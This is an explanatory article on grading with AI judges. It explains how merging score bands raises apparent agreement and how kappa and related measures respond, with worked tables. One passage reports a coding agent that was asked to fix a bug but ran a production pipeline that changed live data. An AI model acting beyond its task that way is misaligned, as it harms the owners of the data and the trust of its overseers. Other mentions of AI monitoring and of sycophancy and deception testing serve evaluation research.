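# Coarse and fine score bands in rubric-based evaluation

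## Rubrics, judges and score bands

Rubric-based evaluation is a way of grading work that has no single right answer, such as an essay, a summary, or the record of what a software agent did during a task. A rubric is a set of written criteria that describes what each score or level means. Teachers and examiners have used rubrics for decades. More recently, AI developers have handed much of the grading to language models, called judges in this role, because having people read thousands of responses is slow and expensive.

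Judges make mistakes, so evaluators check their scores against those of human annotators, which serve as the standard. But on a scale from 1 to 10, two careful people will often score the same piece of work differently, so it seems harsh to call the judge wrong for being one point away from one of them. Some evaluators therefore merge neighbouring scores into a few broad bands and check only whether the judge's and annotator's scores fall in the same band. This raises the judge's measured accuracy by an amount that depends on where the bands begin and end.

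### How a judge arrives at a score

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of grading, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which lead to one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which lead to a separate score for each criterion. With either type, the evaluator writes a prompt that contains the original question, the response and the rubric, and asks the model for a number.

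*Judging the Judges* (2026) prints such a prompt in full. The prompt describes the model as an expert evaluator and asks for a single whole number, with no explanation. On the five-point scale, 1 means very poor, 2 poor, 3 neutral, 4 good and 5 excellent. The ten-point scale applies each of these descriptions to two numbers, so 7 and 8 both mean "good", and the prompt has no wording to help a judge choose between them.

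Other set-ups use scales that run to 10. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), judges read whole sessions of AI coding agents and rate the severity of what went wrong, from no issue at the bottom to catastrophic, irreversible harm at 10. Petri is an open-source toolbox for testing AI models for tendencies such as deception. According to its documentation, Petri's judge gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of several dimensions, along with a summary, its reasons and quotations from the transcript. Anthropic, which launched Petri, has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

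### Where the reference score comes from

To check a judge, an evaluator needs a reference score for each item, which is the score treated as correct. It may come from one annotator or combine the scores of several, and the choice matters.

*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) shows how much the human scores used as a standard can vary. Two annotators independently scored each response after a 30-minute training session, using a rubric and a sample answer worth the top score of 5. They gave the same score in 52.2% of cases, differed by one point in 30.7%, and differed by more in the remaining 17.1%. The study treated one-point gaps as agreement and averaged the two scores. That is a reasonable compromise, but a judge that answers in whole numbers can never exactly match the 3.5 that results from averaging a 3 and a 4.

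*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots handle stored memories about their users, used the median of several people's scores to choose among candidate judges. It used a single annotator's scores to estimate how often the chosen judge erred.

Some reference scores come from AI models rather than people. Apollo Research planted failures in real coding sessions and used a pipeline of several AI models, which were told what the failure was, to set the severity. Its staff reviewed 100 of the results by hand and agreed with 99. Apollo Research still warns that this is circular, since judges are rated by how well they agree with other AI models. An example in the same report shows how much a rubric leaves to the judge's discretion. An agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, changing live data. The reference severity was 8, though Apollo's own researchers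 thought 7 or 8 justifiable. Seven judges scored the same session between 2 and 7.

### Exact agreement, bands and band accuracy

Exact agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same score on the full scale. Judges often do poorly on this strict measure even when their scores are close to the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one judge on four graded criteria, using reference labels that were also written by a language model. Depending on the criterion, the judge matched the reference exactly on 38% to 58% of items but came within one step on 85% to 93%. They call the exact-agreement figures misleadingly low and name coarser scales as one partial remedy.

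A band is a run of neighbouring scores treated as one category, also called a "bin" or "bucket" in many papers. A band edge is the point between two scores that separates one band from the next. For example, *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports its results on the Spanish university scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and is divided into Fail, Pass, Merit and Distinction by edges at 5, 7 and 9. Three examiners marked the same students, and their average marks lay within about a fifth of a point of one another, but the share of students each examiner failed ranged from 39.1% to 44.8%.

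Band accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's score and the reference score fall in the same band. If the annotator gives an item a reference score of 6 and the judge gives it 7, the item counts as a match only if 6 and 7 are in the same band.

| Categories | Annotator's 6 | Judge's 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate points | 6 | 7 | Miss |
| 1–3, 4–7, 8–10 | 4–7 | 4–7 | Match |
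| 1–6, 7–10 | 1–6 | 7–10 | Miss |

Every row has the same item and two scores, and only the band edges differ. With the middle row's bands, scores of 4 and 7 would also match, although they are three points apart, while scores of 7 and 8 would not.

An edge between 6 and 7 is quite common. Spanish grades change from Pass to Merit there, and the descriptions in the ten-point prompt from *Judging the Judges* change from neutral to good. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same edge. Bloom is a tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, such as sycophancy, and has a judge score from 1 to 10 how strongly the tested model showed it. To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and sorted both sets of scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). If one score is 6 and the other is 7, they fall in different bands and count as a disagreement.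 This distinction matters because Bloom's headline figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

Band accuracy also differs from accuracy that counts near misses as correct. On 52 responses in *PersistBench*, scored from 1 to 5, the judge matched the annotator's score exactly on 54% and came within one point on 88%. With two bands, 3 and above for failure and below 3 for acceptable, the judge matched the annotator's band on 79%. It missed the band on 11 responses, but the scores differed by more than one point on only 6, so at least five of the misses were one-point differences that crossed the band boundary.

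### Two practices called coarse scoring

Researchers use the word "coarse" for two practices that are easy to confuse.

One way to produce coarse bands is to have raters use the full scale and let an analyst merge their scores afterward. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) collected crowd workers' judgments of truthfulness on six levels, then regrouped them into three or two to simulate a coarser scale without paying to run the whole experiment again. Merging leaves the original scores intact, so the analyst can try other band boundaries. A ten-point scale can be split into three bands in 36 ways, which gives an analyst who looks at the scores before choosing a split considerable freedom to influence the result.

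The other practice is to offer raters fewer options from the start. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people and AI models score the same material on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with instructions that differed only in the range. The human sessions were about a week or more apart, so that annotators would be less likely to remember their earlier answers. When the scale itself is coarse, the raters decide where a middling item belongs, and there is no finer score to go back to. Someone who has only three options may well think about an item differently from someone who gives it a 6 that an analyst later files under "medium", so evidence about one practice is at best indirect evidence about the other.

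"Coarse" can also describe how much text the rater judges at a time, rather than how few score bands the scale has. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had physicians use a five-point scale to rate answers to patients' medical questions, either as a whole (which they call coarse) or one sentence at a time (fine-grained). After collecting the ratings, they also merged the five points into three, which is coarsening in the score-band sense.

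### Why evaluators merge, and what worries their critics

The usual reason for merging score bands is that people who agree about quality may still give different scores. In *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on financial tasks, the two annotators ranked the models in the same order for final answer quality, but their scores differed by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Such differences often reflect annotator idiosyncrasy, a lasting personal way of scoring, such as leniency. If two people differ only in this way, counting the difference as error seems wrong. Bologna and colleagues merged "agree" and "partially agree" for a similar reason, having found that the distinction added variability and nothing of value.

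*Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) tested coarser bands in a survey about replies to hateful claims. Agreement among respondents was low, and the researchers suspected that people were treating "good" and "very good" as much the same answer, so they merged the five options into positive and non-positive. Agreement beyond chance then rose on three of the four questions, most of all on how well a reply challenged the stereotype (from 0.14 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect). It fell from 0.35 to 0.32 on factual correction, which had the highest agreement before the merge. In this sample of 80 examples, the suspicion seems right for some questions but not all.

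*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that experts' agreement on exact scores was often close to zero after correction for chance. It then listed the ideas each expert scored above that expert's own median, and in many settings the overlap between these lists was higher than the agreement on exact scores. The paper concludes that experts share a rough sense of which ideas are strong. This may well be true, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because only the first is corrected for chance. The overlap measure divides the number of ideas on both lists by the number on either, so two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about a third.

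A second reason for merging is how the scores are used. Gupta and colleagues say that they often use score thresholds to decide whether a behaviour is present, so they care more about getting the extremes right than about matching people across the whole scale. This seems a stronger reason than annotators' habits, because it also implies that the edge of a band should go at the score where somebody's decision changes.

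Merging scores into bands can make any judge look better, including a bad one. Two raters who gave the same score stay in the same band wherever the edges fall, so merging can add matches but never remove them. Some of the added matches are due to chance. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if two raters kept their overall score frequencies but scored items independently. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) gives the simplest cases: raters who choose at random agree half the time with two equally common categories and a quarter of the time with four. If all ten scores are equally common, a judge that picks scores at random will match the annotator on 10% of items. With bands 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, the same judge will match on 34%. The standard remedy is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

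Two other measures don't use bands. Mean absolute error is the average distance in points between the judge's score and the reference score. The lowest error for a single judge in Apollo Research's tests was 0.90 on the ten-point scale, so a disagreement between a 6 and a 7 is ordinary. Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of items, regardless of the scores they give, and a value of 1 means the order is identical. The best judge in Gupta and colleagues' comparison with hand-labelled transcripts reached 0.86. Rank correlation is enough for finding the 50 worst transcripts, since that depends only on their order. Reviewing everything scored above 8 requires accurate scores, so mean absolute error matters more there.

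Two annotators can correlate perfectly and still be systematically offset, as James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*. If a judge always scores exactly one point above the annotator, its rank correlation is 1, its mean absolute error is one point, and its exact agreement is zero. When the scores are grouped into bands 1–6 and 7–10, the judge picks a different band from the annotator only for items the annotator scored 6.

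## How merging scores raises the share of matches

An agreement table shows where the extra matches come from. It has a row for each score the first rater can give and a column for each score the second can give. The cell in row i and column j holds p(i, j), the share of items that received i from the first rater and j from the second. Items that received the same score from both raters are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so exact agreement is the sum of the diagonal cells.

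*The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (Warrens, 2012) uses ratings from two neurologists who sorted the same 149 people by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of people who received that pair of ratings, with the first neurologist's ratings in the rows and the second's in the columns.

| | Certain | Probable | Possible | Doubtful or no |
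|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 25.5 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Probable | 22.1 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Possible | 6.7 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Doubtful or no | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 6.7 |

The two neurologists agree on 43.0% of people, the sum of the table's diagonal. Suppose an analyst merges "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful or no". The table now has two rows and two columns, and each diagonal cell combines four cells of the old table. The top left cell adds the 22.1% and 3.4% of people whom one neurologist called certain and the other probable. The bottom right cell adds the 4.0% and 2.0% whom one called possible and the other doubtful or no. Agreement rises to 74.5%, although the neurologists' diagnoses haven't changed.

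The same identity holds for any table:

band accuracy = exact agreement + the sum of p(i, j) over all pairs of different scores i and j that share a band

The added terms are shares of items, which can't be negative, so merging never lowers raw agreement. Agreement stays the same only if all the added cells are empty. Merging can lower Cohen's kappa, however, as Warrens (2010) proved in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*.

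How much merging raises a judge's share of matches depends on where its misses lie in the table. On one five-level score, a judge in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) matched the human score exactly on 66.7% of 135 examples. Of the 45 misses, 43 were only one level off. These lie in the cells next to the diagonal, which are the first to count as matches when neighbouring scores are merged.

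The proof also assumes the same items before and after merging. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had a judge label what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user disagreed with it. On items where two human annotators agreed, the judge matched them 44.9% of the time with four categories and 85.2% after the researchers merged the four into "keep" and "drop". Merging alone could produce a rise that large. But merging also creates agreement between annotators, so an evaluator who keeps only the items they agree on may keep more items after merging. The two percentages would then describe different sets of items.

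### Fewer bands can still mean fewer matches

Merging score bands removes the edges between them. The judge and the annotator disagree on an item when at least one edge lies between their scores, so removing edges can't create a new disagreement. Moving an edge can, which is why three bands don't always give a higher share of matches than five.

Suppose that on 60 of 100 items the judge gives the same score as the annotator. On another 30 the annotator gives 7 and the judge 8, and on the last 10 the annotator gives 6 and the judge 7. With five bands of two scores each (1–2, 3–4 and so on), the judge matches on 90 items, because 7 and 8 share a band. With bands 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, it matches on 70, because 6 and 7 share a band but 7 and 8 do not. Neither figure could have been lower than the 60% on the full scale, because both sets of bands are made by merging single scores. But the three bands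 can't be made by merging the five, so their match rate can be lower than that of the five.

Only a minority of moves to fewer bands are guaranteed not to lower the share of matches. Warrens (2015), in *Additive kappa can be increased by combining adjacent categories*, gives a formula for the number of ways to merge neighbouring scores. Forming m bands from c scores means choosing m − 1 edges out of c − 1 possible ones, so ten scores can form five bands in 126 ways and three bands in 36. Any particular five-band scheme has four edges, and only six of the 36 three-band schemes take both their edges from those four. The other 30 could produce a lower share of matches than the five-band scheme.

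The gain varies even among true mergers. Shunyu Liu, Minghao Liu and colleagues tested how often their judge agreed with people for *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of AI agents that search the web for information. The judge scored responses from 0 to 10. They sorted its scores into five bands, drew ten responses from each, and had people rescore all 50. Judge and human fell in the same band on 24 of the 50, or 48%. Merging the five bands into three would raise this to between 66% and 80%, depending on which boundaries are kept, and merging them into two would raise it to between 82% and 96%. In all 26 mismatches the human score was in the higher band, so this judge was consistently harsher than people. Merging bands doesn't correct that harshness, but it counts fewer of the resulting differences as mismatches.

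### One judge on four sets of bands

In a hypothetical example, an annotator uses all ten scores equally often. A judge gives the same score as the annotator with probability 0.4, a score one point higher or lower with probability 0.2 each, and a score two points higher or lower with probability 0.1 each. If the judge's score would fall below 1 or above 10, it gives 1 or 10 instead.

If the annotator gives a 4, the judge gives a 4 with probability 0.4, a 3 or a 5 with probability 0.2 each, and a 2 or a 6 with probability 0.1 each. On the full scale, the judge matches the annotator 40% of the time. With bands 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, a 4, 5 or 6 from the judge counts as a match, so the two match 70% of the time. If the annotator gives a 1, the judge cannot go lower, so the 0.3 probability of a lower score is added to the probability of a 1, and exact agreement is 70%. The table lists the chance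 of a match, in percent, for every score. Each row covers two scores because the scale is symmetrical.

| Annotator's score | Ten points | Five bands of two | 1–3, 4–7, 8–10 | 1–5, 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 10 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 or 9 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 or 8 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| 4 or 7 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| 5 or 6 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| **All items** | **46** | **68** | **84** | **92** |
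| Guessing judge, all items | 10 | 20 | 34 | 50 |

The judge is the same in every column, but its accuracy doubles from 46% to 92% because the evaluator merges scores after the judge has assigned them.

These totals can be checked quickly by counting the edges between bands. The judge crosses the edge between 5 and 6 with probability 0.3 when the annotator gives a 5, and with probability 0.1 when the annotator gives a 4. The same probabilities apply in the other direction for a 6 and a 7. That adds up to 0.8 of a miss for every ten items, so the edge lowers the match rate by eight percentage points. The match rate is therefore 92% with one edge, 84% with two and 68% with four. The full scale has nine edges, which together account for 70 points, since the outermost two account for only seven each. But this counts each two-point miss twice, because it crosses two edges. Correcting for that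 adds back 16 points, for a match rate of 46%.

The share of matches rises steadily from 68% to 84% to 92% because the annotator spreads scores evenly, so nearly every edge between bands removes the same number of matches. When scores cluster in one part of the scale, an edge there removes far more matches than an edge in an empty part. The proof doesn't imply the steady rise, because none of these three sets of bands is a merger of another.

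A fixed pass mark for agreement means little when merging scores can turn a fail into a pass. *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* (Stemler, 2004) reports a typical guideline that raters should agree on at least 70% of items. The invented judge fails that test with ten points, narrowly fails with five bands, and passes comfortably with three.

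### Accuracy without any skill

The last row of the table covers a judge that picks scores at random. Its chance of landing in a given band equals the band's share of the scale, so with three bands it matches 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 34% of the time. With two equal bands, it matches half the time.

The invented judge beats guessing by 36 points on the full scale, 48 with five bands, 50 with three and 42 with two. So the move from three bands to two raises its accuracy by eight points while narrowing its lead over a guesser by the same amount. (Cohen's kappa, which divides the lead by the room left above chance, still rises.)

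Using few categories also makes agreement between people look better than it is. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two researchers who decided which of 15 studies to include in a review. They agreed on ten, or 67%, but given how often each of them said yes, 45% agreement would be expected by chance. Counting near misses as correct, the other common way to loosen the standard, has the same problem on short scales. On a scale from 1 to 4, Stemler would be surprised by less than 90% agreement within one point, but random guessing reaches 62.5%.

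Annotators rarely use a scale evenly, and this raises the floor further. If 80% of the reference scores lie in one band, a judge that gives every item a score in that band is right 80% of the time, even if it reads none of the items.

In *ICLE++* (2026), trained annotators scored about a thousand essays from 1 to 4 in half-point steps. For overall quality, 37% of the essays received a 3, the most common score, so a judge that always answers 3 would have an exact agreement of 37%. If an evaluator merged the scores into bands of 1–2, 2.5–3.5 and 4, the middle band would hold 90% of the essays, and the same judge would score 90%. Many essays received the top score for keeping to the prompt, so the middle band would hold only 53% of them on that criterion. An accuracy of 85% with those bands would therefore be much better than always answering 3 on keeping to the prompt, but worse than always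 answering 3 on overall quality.

The problem is just as serious when evaluators look for rare behaviour. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) checked a judge of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, against human ratings of 73 responses. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts matched the human ratings on 95.89% of them. But only nine of the responses were sycophantic, so a judge that always answered "not sycophantic" would have scored 88%. The judge being tested found six of the nine, which seems more useful to know than the 95.89%.

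Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges of safety violations, tested on 1,000 responses of which 8.3% were violations. One judge was right on 85% of the responses and the other on 90%, but a judge that never reported a violation would have been right on 91.7%. Collot and colleagues prefer the less accurate of the two, which caught 76% of the violations, compared with 57% for the other. They recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers in each category. A judge that always gives the same answer gets one category entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, so it scores 50% with two bands and 33% with three, however the items are distributed.

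### Sampling error

All the figures for the invented judge are long-run averages. An evaluator with 100 items gets only an estimate, which would probably differ on another 100 items from the same source. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation and equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. For an accuracy of 84% on 100 items, it is 3.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about seven points, each way, so it runs from roughly 77% to 91%.

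Even that interval is slightly optimistic. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that at 100 items, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. For 84 matches out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 90%. The choice of formula matters more after merging, because merging pushes accuracy towards 100%, where the standard formula is least reliable. If a judge matches the annotator's band on all 40 of 40 items, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the judge could never be wrong, while the Wilson interval has a lower limit of 91%.

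Both formulas assume that the items are independent, but responses to the same prompt may not be. They also assume that the evaluator chose the bands before looking at the scores.

Many published evaluations don't report such an interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% included any statistics.

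An evaluator can also use the standard error formula to calculate how many items are needed. *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, used it to plan a human check of AI-written labels. A margin of five points either way at 95% confidence requires 385 items if accuracy is 50%, the worst case, and about 207 if accuracy is 84%. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of AI judges against human annotators, recommends at least 100 items because it found that models that passed with 300 had usually passed by about 100. It adds that more items help for comparing models.

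With a small sample, merging scores does the most harm when comparing judges. Suppose a second judge is exact with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4 and misses by two points in each direction with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1. It matches on 37% of items on the full ten-point scale, 60% with five bands, 80% with three and 90% with two. The first judge's lead shrinks from nine percentage points on the full scale to two with two bands, while the margin of error on 100 items shrinks only from about ten percentage points to five. If each judge scores a separate sample, an evaluator needs roughly seven times as many items to tell them apart with two bands as on the full scale. Testing both judges on the same items and computing an interval for the item-by-item difference, as Bowyer and colleagues describe, usually reduces the number needed, because both judges then score the same easy and hard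 cases.

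## Agreement corrected for chance after merging

Cohen's kappa is meant to remove the advantage that broad bands give to guessing:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance. p_e is the sum, over all categories, of the share of items the judge puts in a category times the share the annotator puts there. Kappa is 1 when the two always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often.

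For the invented judge of the previous section, kappa on the full ten-point scale is (0.46 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.60 with five bands, 0.76 with three and 0.84 with two. On the widely used verbal scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, these values are "fair", "moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect". All four describe the same judge, so correcting for chance doesn't make results with different numbers of bands comparable.

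The correction fails because this judge's misses are all within two points of the annotator's score, so broad bands turn most of them into matches. A second judge that copies the annotator's score 40% of the time and otherwise picks a score at random also has an exact agreement of 46% and a kappa of 0.40. Its kappa stays at 0.40 with any bands, and with two bands it matches on only 70% of items, compared with 92% for the first judge. Kappa would cancel the effect of merging if judges' scores were always either right or random, but a real judge's misses are usually closer to the right score than random picks would be.

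### Which mergers raise kappa

The 2010 proof by Warrens that merging can lower kappa covers any nontrivial table with three or more categories: some merger of two categories raises kappa and some other merger lowers it. The proof uses a condition that H. J. A. Schouten published in 1986. Write p_i for the share of items the first rater puts in category i, and q_i for the second rater's share. Merging categories i and j raises kappa if, and only if,

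[p(i, j) + p(j, i)] / (p_i q_j + p_j q_i) > (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator on the left is the share of items on which one rater chose i and the other chose j, and the denominator is the share expected by chance. So the left side measures how often the raters confuse these two categories, relative to chance. The right side is the same ratio for all disagreements together, and it equals 1 − κ.

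Merging two categories removes their confusions from both totals on the right. If the pair's ratio was above the overall ratio, the ratio for the remaining disagreements falls and kappa rises, much as the average height of a class falls when a tall pupil leaves. The theorem follows because the overall ratio is a weighted average of the pairs' ratios, so unless every pair has the same ratio, at least one is above the average and at least one is below.

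Warrens illustrates the theorem with data that Jacob Cohen used when he introduced kappa in 1960. The mothers and fathers of 200 families each chose which of three personality descriptions best fitted their oldest child. They agreed on 70% of the children, chance agreement was 41%, and kappa was 0.492. The table applies Schouten's condition to each possible merger.

| Types merged | Parents split between them | Expected by chance | Ratio | Matches after merging | Kappa after merging |
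|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all pairs together) | 30% | 59% | 0.51 | 70% | 0.492 |
| 1 and 2 | 12% | 33% | 0.36 | 82% | 0.308 |
| 1 and 3 | 10% | 17% | 0.59 | 80% | 0.524 |
| 2 and 3 | 8% | 9% | 0.89 | 78% | 0.560 |

Merging types 1 and 2 adds the most matches, but it is the only one of the three mergers that lowers kappa. Parents split between these types more often than between any other pair. However, both types are common, so chance predicts almost three times as many such splits. Types 2 and 3 are rarer overall, and parents split between types 2 and 3 nearly as often as chance predicts. Ranking the mergers by raw agreement gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by kappa.

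The theorem has an exception. Warrens's 2010 paper treats a table as nontrivial if at least two cells off the diagonal are nonzero and differ from each other, but this condition is slightly too loose. Warrens (2014), in *On Agreement Tables with Constant Kappa Values*, gives a table of 50 items that meets the condition but has a kappa of 0.60 whichever categories an analyst merges, because every pair of categories has the same ratio. The judge that copies or guesses also produces such tables. On a ten-point scale, all 45 pairs of scores would need exactly the same ratio, so evaluators are unlikely to encounter the exception by accident.

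Merging categories does not systematically raise kappa. *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average* (Warrens, 2011) shows that the kappas from all mergers of a given type, such as every way of joining two categories, have a weighted average equal to the original kappa, where each weight is 1 − p_e in that merger's table. For the parents, the weights are 0.26, 0.42 and 0.50, and the weighted average of the three new kappas is 0.492. When kappa rises in practice, it is because analysts choose to merge the categories that raters confuse.

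### When only neighbouring scores can merge

The three personality types have no order, so any two of them can merge. On a scale from 1 to 10, it only makes sense to merge neighbouring scores, which make up nine of the 45 possible pairs. The theorem does not guarantee that at least one of these nine mergers lowers kappa.

For the invented judge, merging any two neighbouring scores raises kappa. The judge and the annotator split between 4 and 5 on 4% of items, compared with 2% expected by chance. That ratio of 2 is far above the overall ratio of 0.6, and the other neighbouring pairs have ratios at least as high. Scores two points apart have a ratio of about 1. Kappa would fall only if we merged scores three or more points apart, which this judge never confuses.

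Warrens also analyses a table of occupational status for 3,500 British fathers and sons, which has five ordered categories and a kappa of 0.182. Merging categories 4 and 5 raises kappa to 0.255, adding category 3 to them raises it to 0.329, and adding category 2 raises it to 0.406. Warrens lowers kappa by instead merging 1 with 3 (0.179), then 2 with 4 (0.162), and then adding 5 to the group of 1 and 3 (−0.282). Each merge in this second series joins categories that are not adjacent, so an analyst who merges only neighbouring categories could make the first series of merges but not the second.

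Merging neighbouring bands doesn't always raise kappa, however. A judge might sometimes read a three-point scale backwards, swapping 1 and 3 but always getting 2 right. It never confuses neighbouring scores, and merging either neighbouring pair lowers kappa. Such judges are presumably rare. An ordinary judge's errors are mostly small, so an evaluator should expect kappa to rise after merging, and the rise is poor evidence that the new bands suit the rubric. Warrens takes an increase as a possible sign that raters easily confuse two categories, but doubts that statistics alone can justify merging them, since the new scale may be more reliable but make less sense.

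### Partial credit for near misses

Much of the trouble comes from how plain kappa treats misses. As *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) objects, it penalises a one-point gap on a five-point rubric as heavily as a four-point gap. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on a scale of n points, a pair of scores i and j earns a credit of 1 − |i − j| / (n − 1). On a ten-point scale, a one-point miss earns eight ninths of a match, and a nine-point miss earns nothing. The result simplifies to

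linearly weighted κ = 1 − (mean absolute error) / (mean absolute error expected by chance)

The invented judge is off by 0.70 points on average, compared with 3.32 expected by chance, so its linearly weighted kappa is 0.79. Quadratic weights use squared distances, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. The table gives all three versions of kappa for this judge, with distance measured in bands after each merger.

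| | Ten points | Five bands of two | 1–3, 4–7, 8–10 | 1–5, 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain kappa | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Linear weights | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

With two bands, every disagreement is by one band, so plain, linearly weighted and quadratically weighted kappa are equal. As the bands are merged down to two, plain kappa doubles, linearly weighted kappa barely changes and quadratically weighted kappa falls. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, found the same pattern more generally: quadratically weighted kappa tends to rise with the number of categories, and linearly weighted kappa seems less sensitive to it.

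The choice of weights can therefore matter as much as the choice of bands. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven AI governance mechanisms on a four-point scale, agreeing on five and differing by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The paper reports the quadratic figure, which was chosen before any ratings were compared, and warns that one more agreement would have raised it to 0.87.

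### An average over every possible edge

Linearly weighted kappa is stable because it uses every band edge. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, builds on work by Vanbelle and Albert to show that it is a weighted average of the plain kappas from every possible two-band split, with each split weighted by its value of 1 − p_e. The average accounts for distance because a three-point miss crosses three edges and so counts as a disagreement in three of the splits.

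Warrens's example comes from two pathologists who each classified 118 tissue slides into five categories: negative, atypical, carcinoma in situ, early invasion and invasive carcinoma. Their linearly weighted kappa was 0.649. The four possible edges gave these results:

| Band edge | Matches | Kappa | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative / atypical | 92.4% | 0.781 | 0.348 |
| Atypical / carcinoma in situ | 83.9% | 0.664 | 0.480 |
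| Carcinoma in situ / early invasion | 84.7% | 0.459 | 0.282 |
| Early invasion / invasive carcinoma | 97.5% | 0.655 | 0.074 |

An analyst who chose a single edge could report a kappa anywhere from 0.459 to 0.781. The average removes that choice and gives little weight to the last edge, where high agreement is easy because nearly all the slides are on one side. For the invented judge, two-band kappas range from 0.63, with the edge between 1 and 2, to 0.84, with the edge in the middle. The linearly weighted kappa combines all nine and is 0.79.

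Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average*, extends the result to any number of bands. A ten-point scale can be merged into three bands in 36 ways, and the weighted average of their linearly weighted kappas, using the same kind of weights, equals the full-scale value. Quadratically weighted kappa lacks this property.

This also restores a guarantee for neighbouring scores. If the kappas after each neighbouring merger average out at the original value, then either every merger leaves kappa unchanged or some raise it and others lower it. Warrens proved this in 2015 for additive kappa, a broader family that lets the analyst set the distance between each pair of neighbouring scores. For the pathologists, merging carcinoma in situ with early invasion raises the linear value from 0.649 to 0.709, and merging negative with atypical lowers it to 0.594. For the invented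 judge, merging 1 and 2 raises it from 0.79 to 0.80, and merging 5 and 6 lowers it to 0.78.

Linear weights assume that all neighbouring scores are equally far apart, which Warrens calls unreasonable for many real scales. An average can also hide lower agreement at the boundary that matters. The first pathologist saw invasion in 23.7% of the slides and the second in only 8.5%. If treatment depends on whether a cancer is invasive, the kappa of 0.459 at that boundary is more useful than the overall 0.649.

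### Bennett's S

Plain and weighted kappa both estimate chance agreement from how often each rater used each category. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed a simpler measure in 1954, which assumes that a guesser picks all n categories equally often:

S = (p_o − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

S depends only on the share of matches and the number of categories. For the two neurologists in the previous section, S is 0.239 and kappa is 0.208. Merging their four diagnoses into two bands, "certain or probable" and the rest, raises S to 0.490 and kappa to about 0.41.

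Warrens shows that merging categories is more favourable to S than to kappa. There is always a merger that raises S, but there may be none that lowers it. In one hypothetical table with three categories, the raters agree on 70% of items and S is 0.55. Each of the three possible mergers raises agreement to 80% and S to 0.60.

Merging two categories raises S if the raters split between them on more than (1 − p_o) / (n − 1)² of the items. On a ten-point scale, that is one eighty-first of all disagreements. The scale has 45 pairs of categories, so an average pair accounts for one forty-fifth of disagreements, and merging it raises S. The increase disappears only when all the bands contain the same number of categories and the analyst averages over every possible way of forming them, including ways that ignore the order. The neurologists' four diagnoses can form two pairs in three ways. The sensible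 pairing gives an S of 0.490, and the other two give 0.087 and 0.141, for an average of 0.239.

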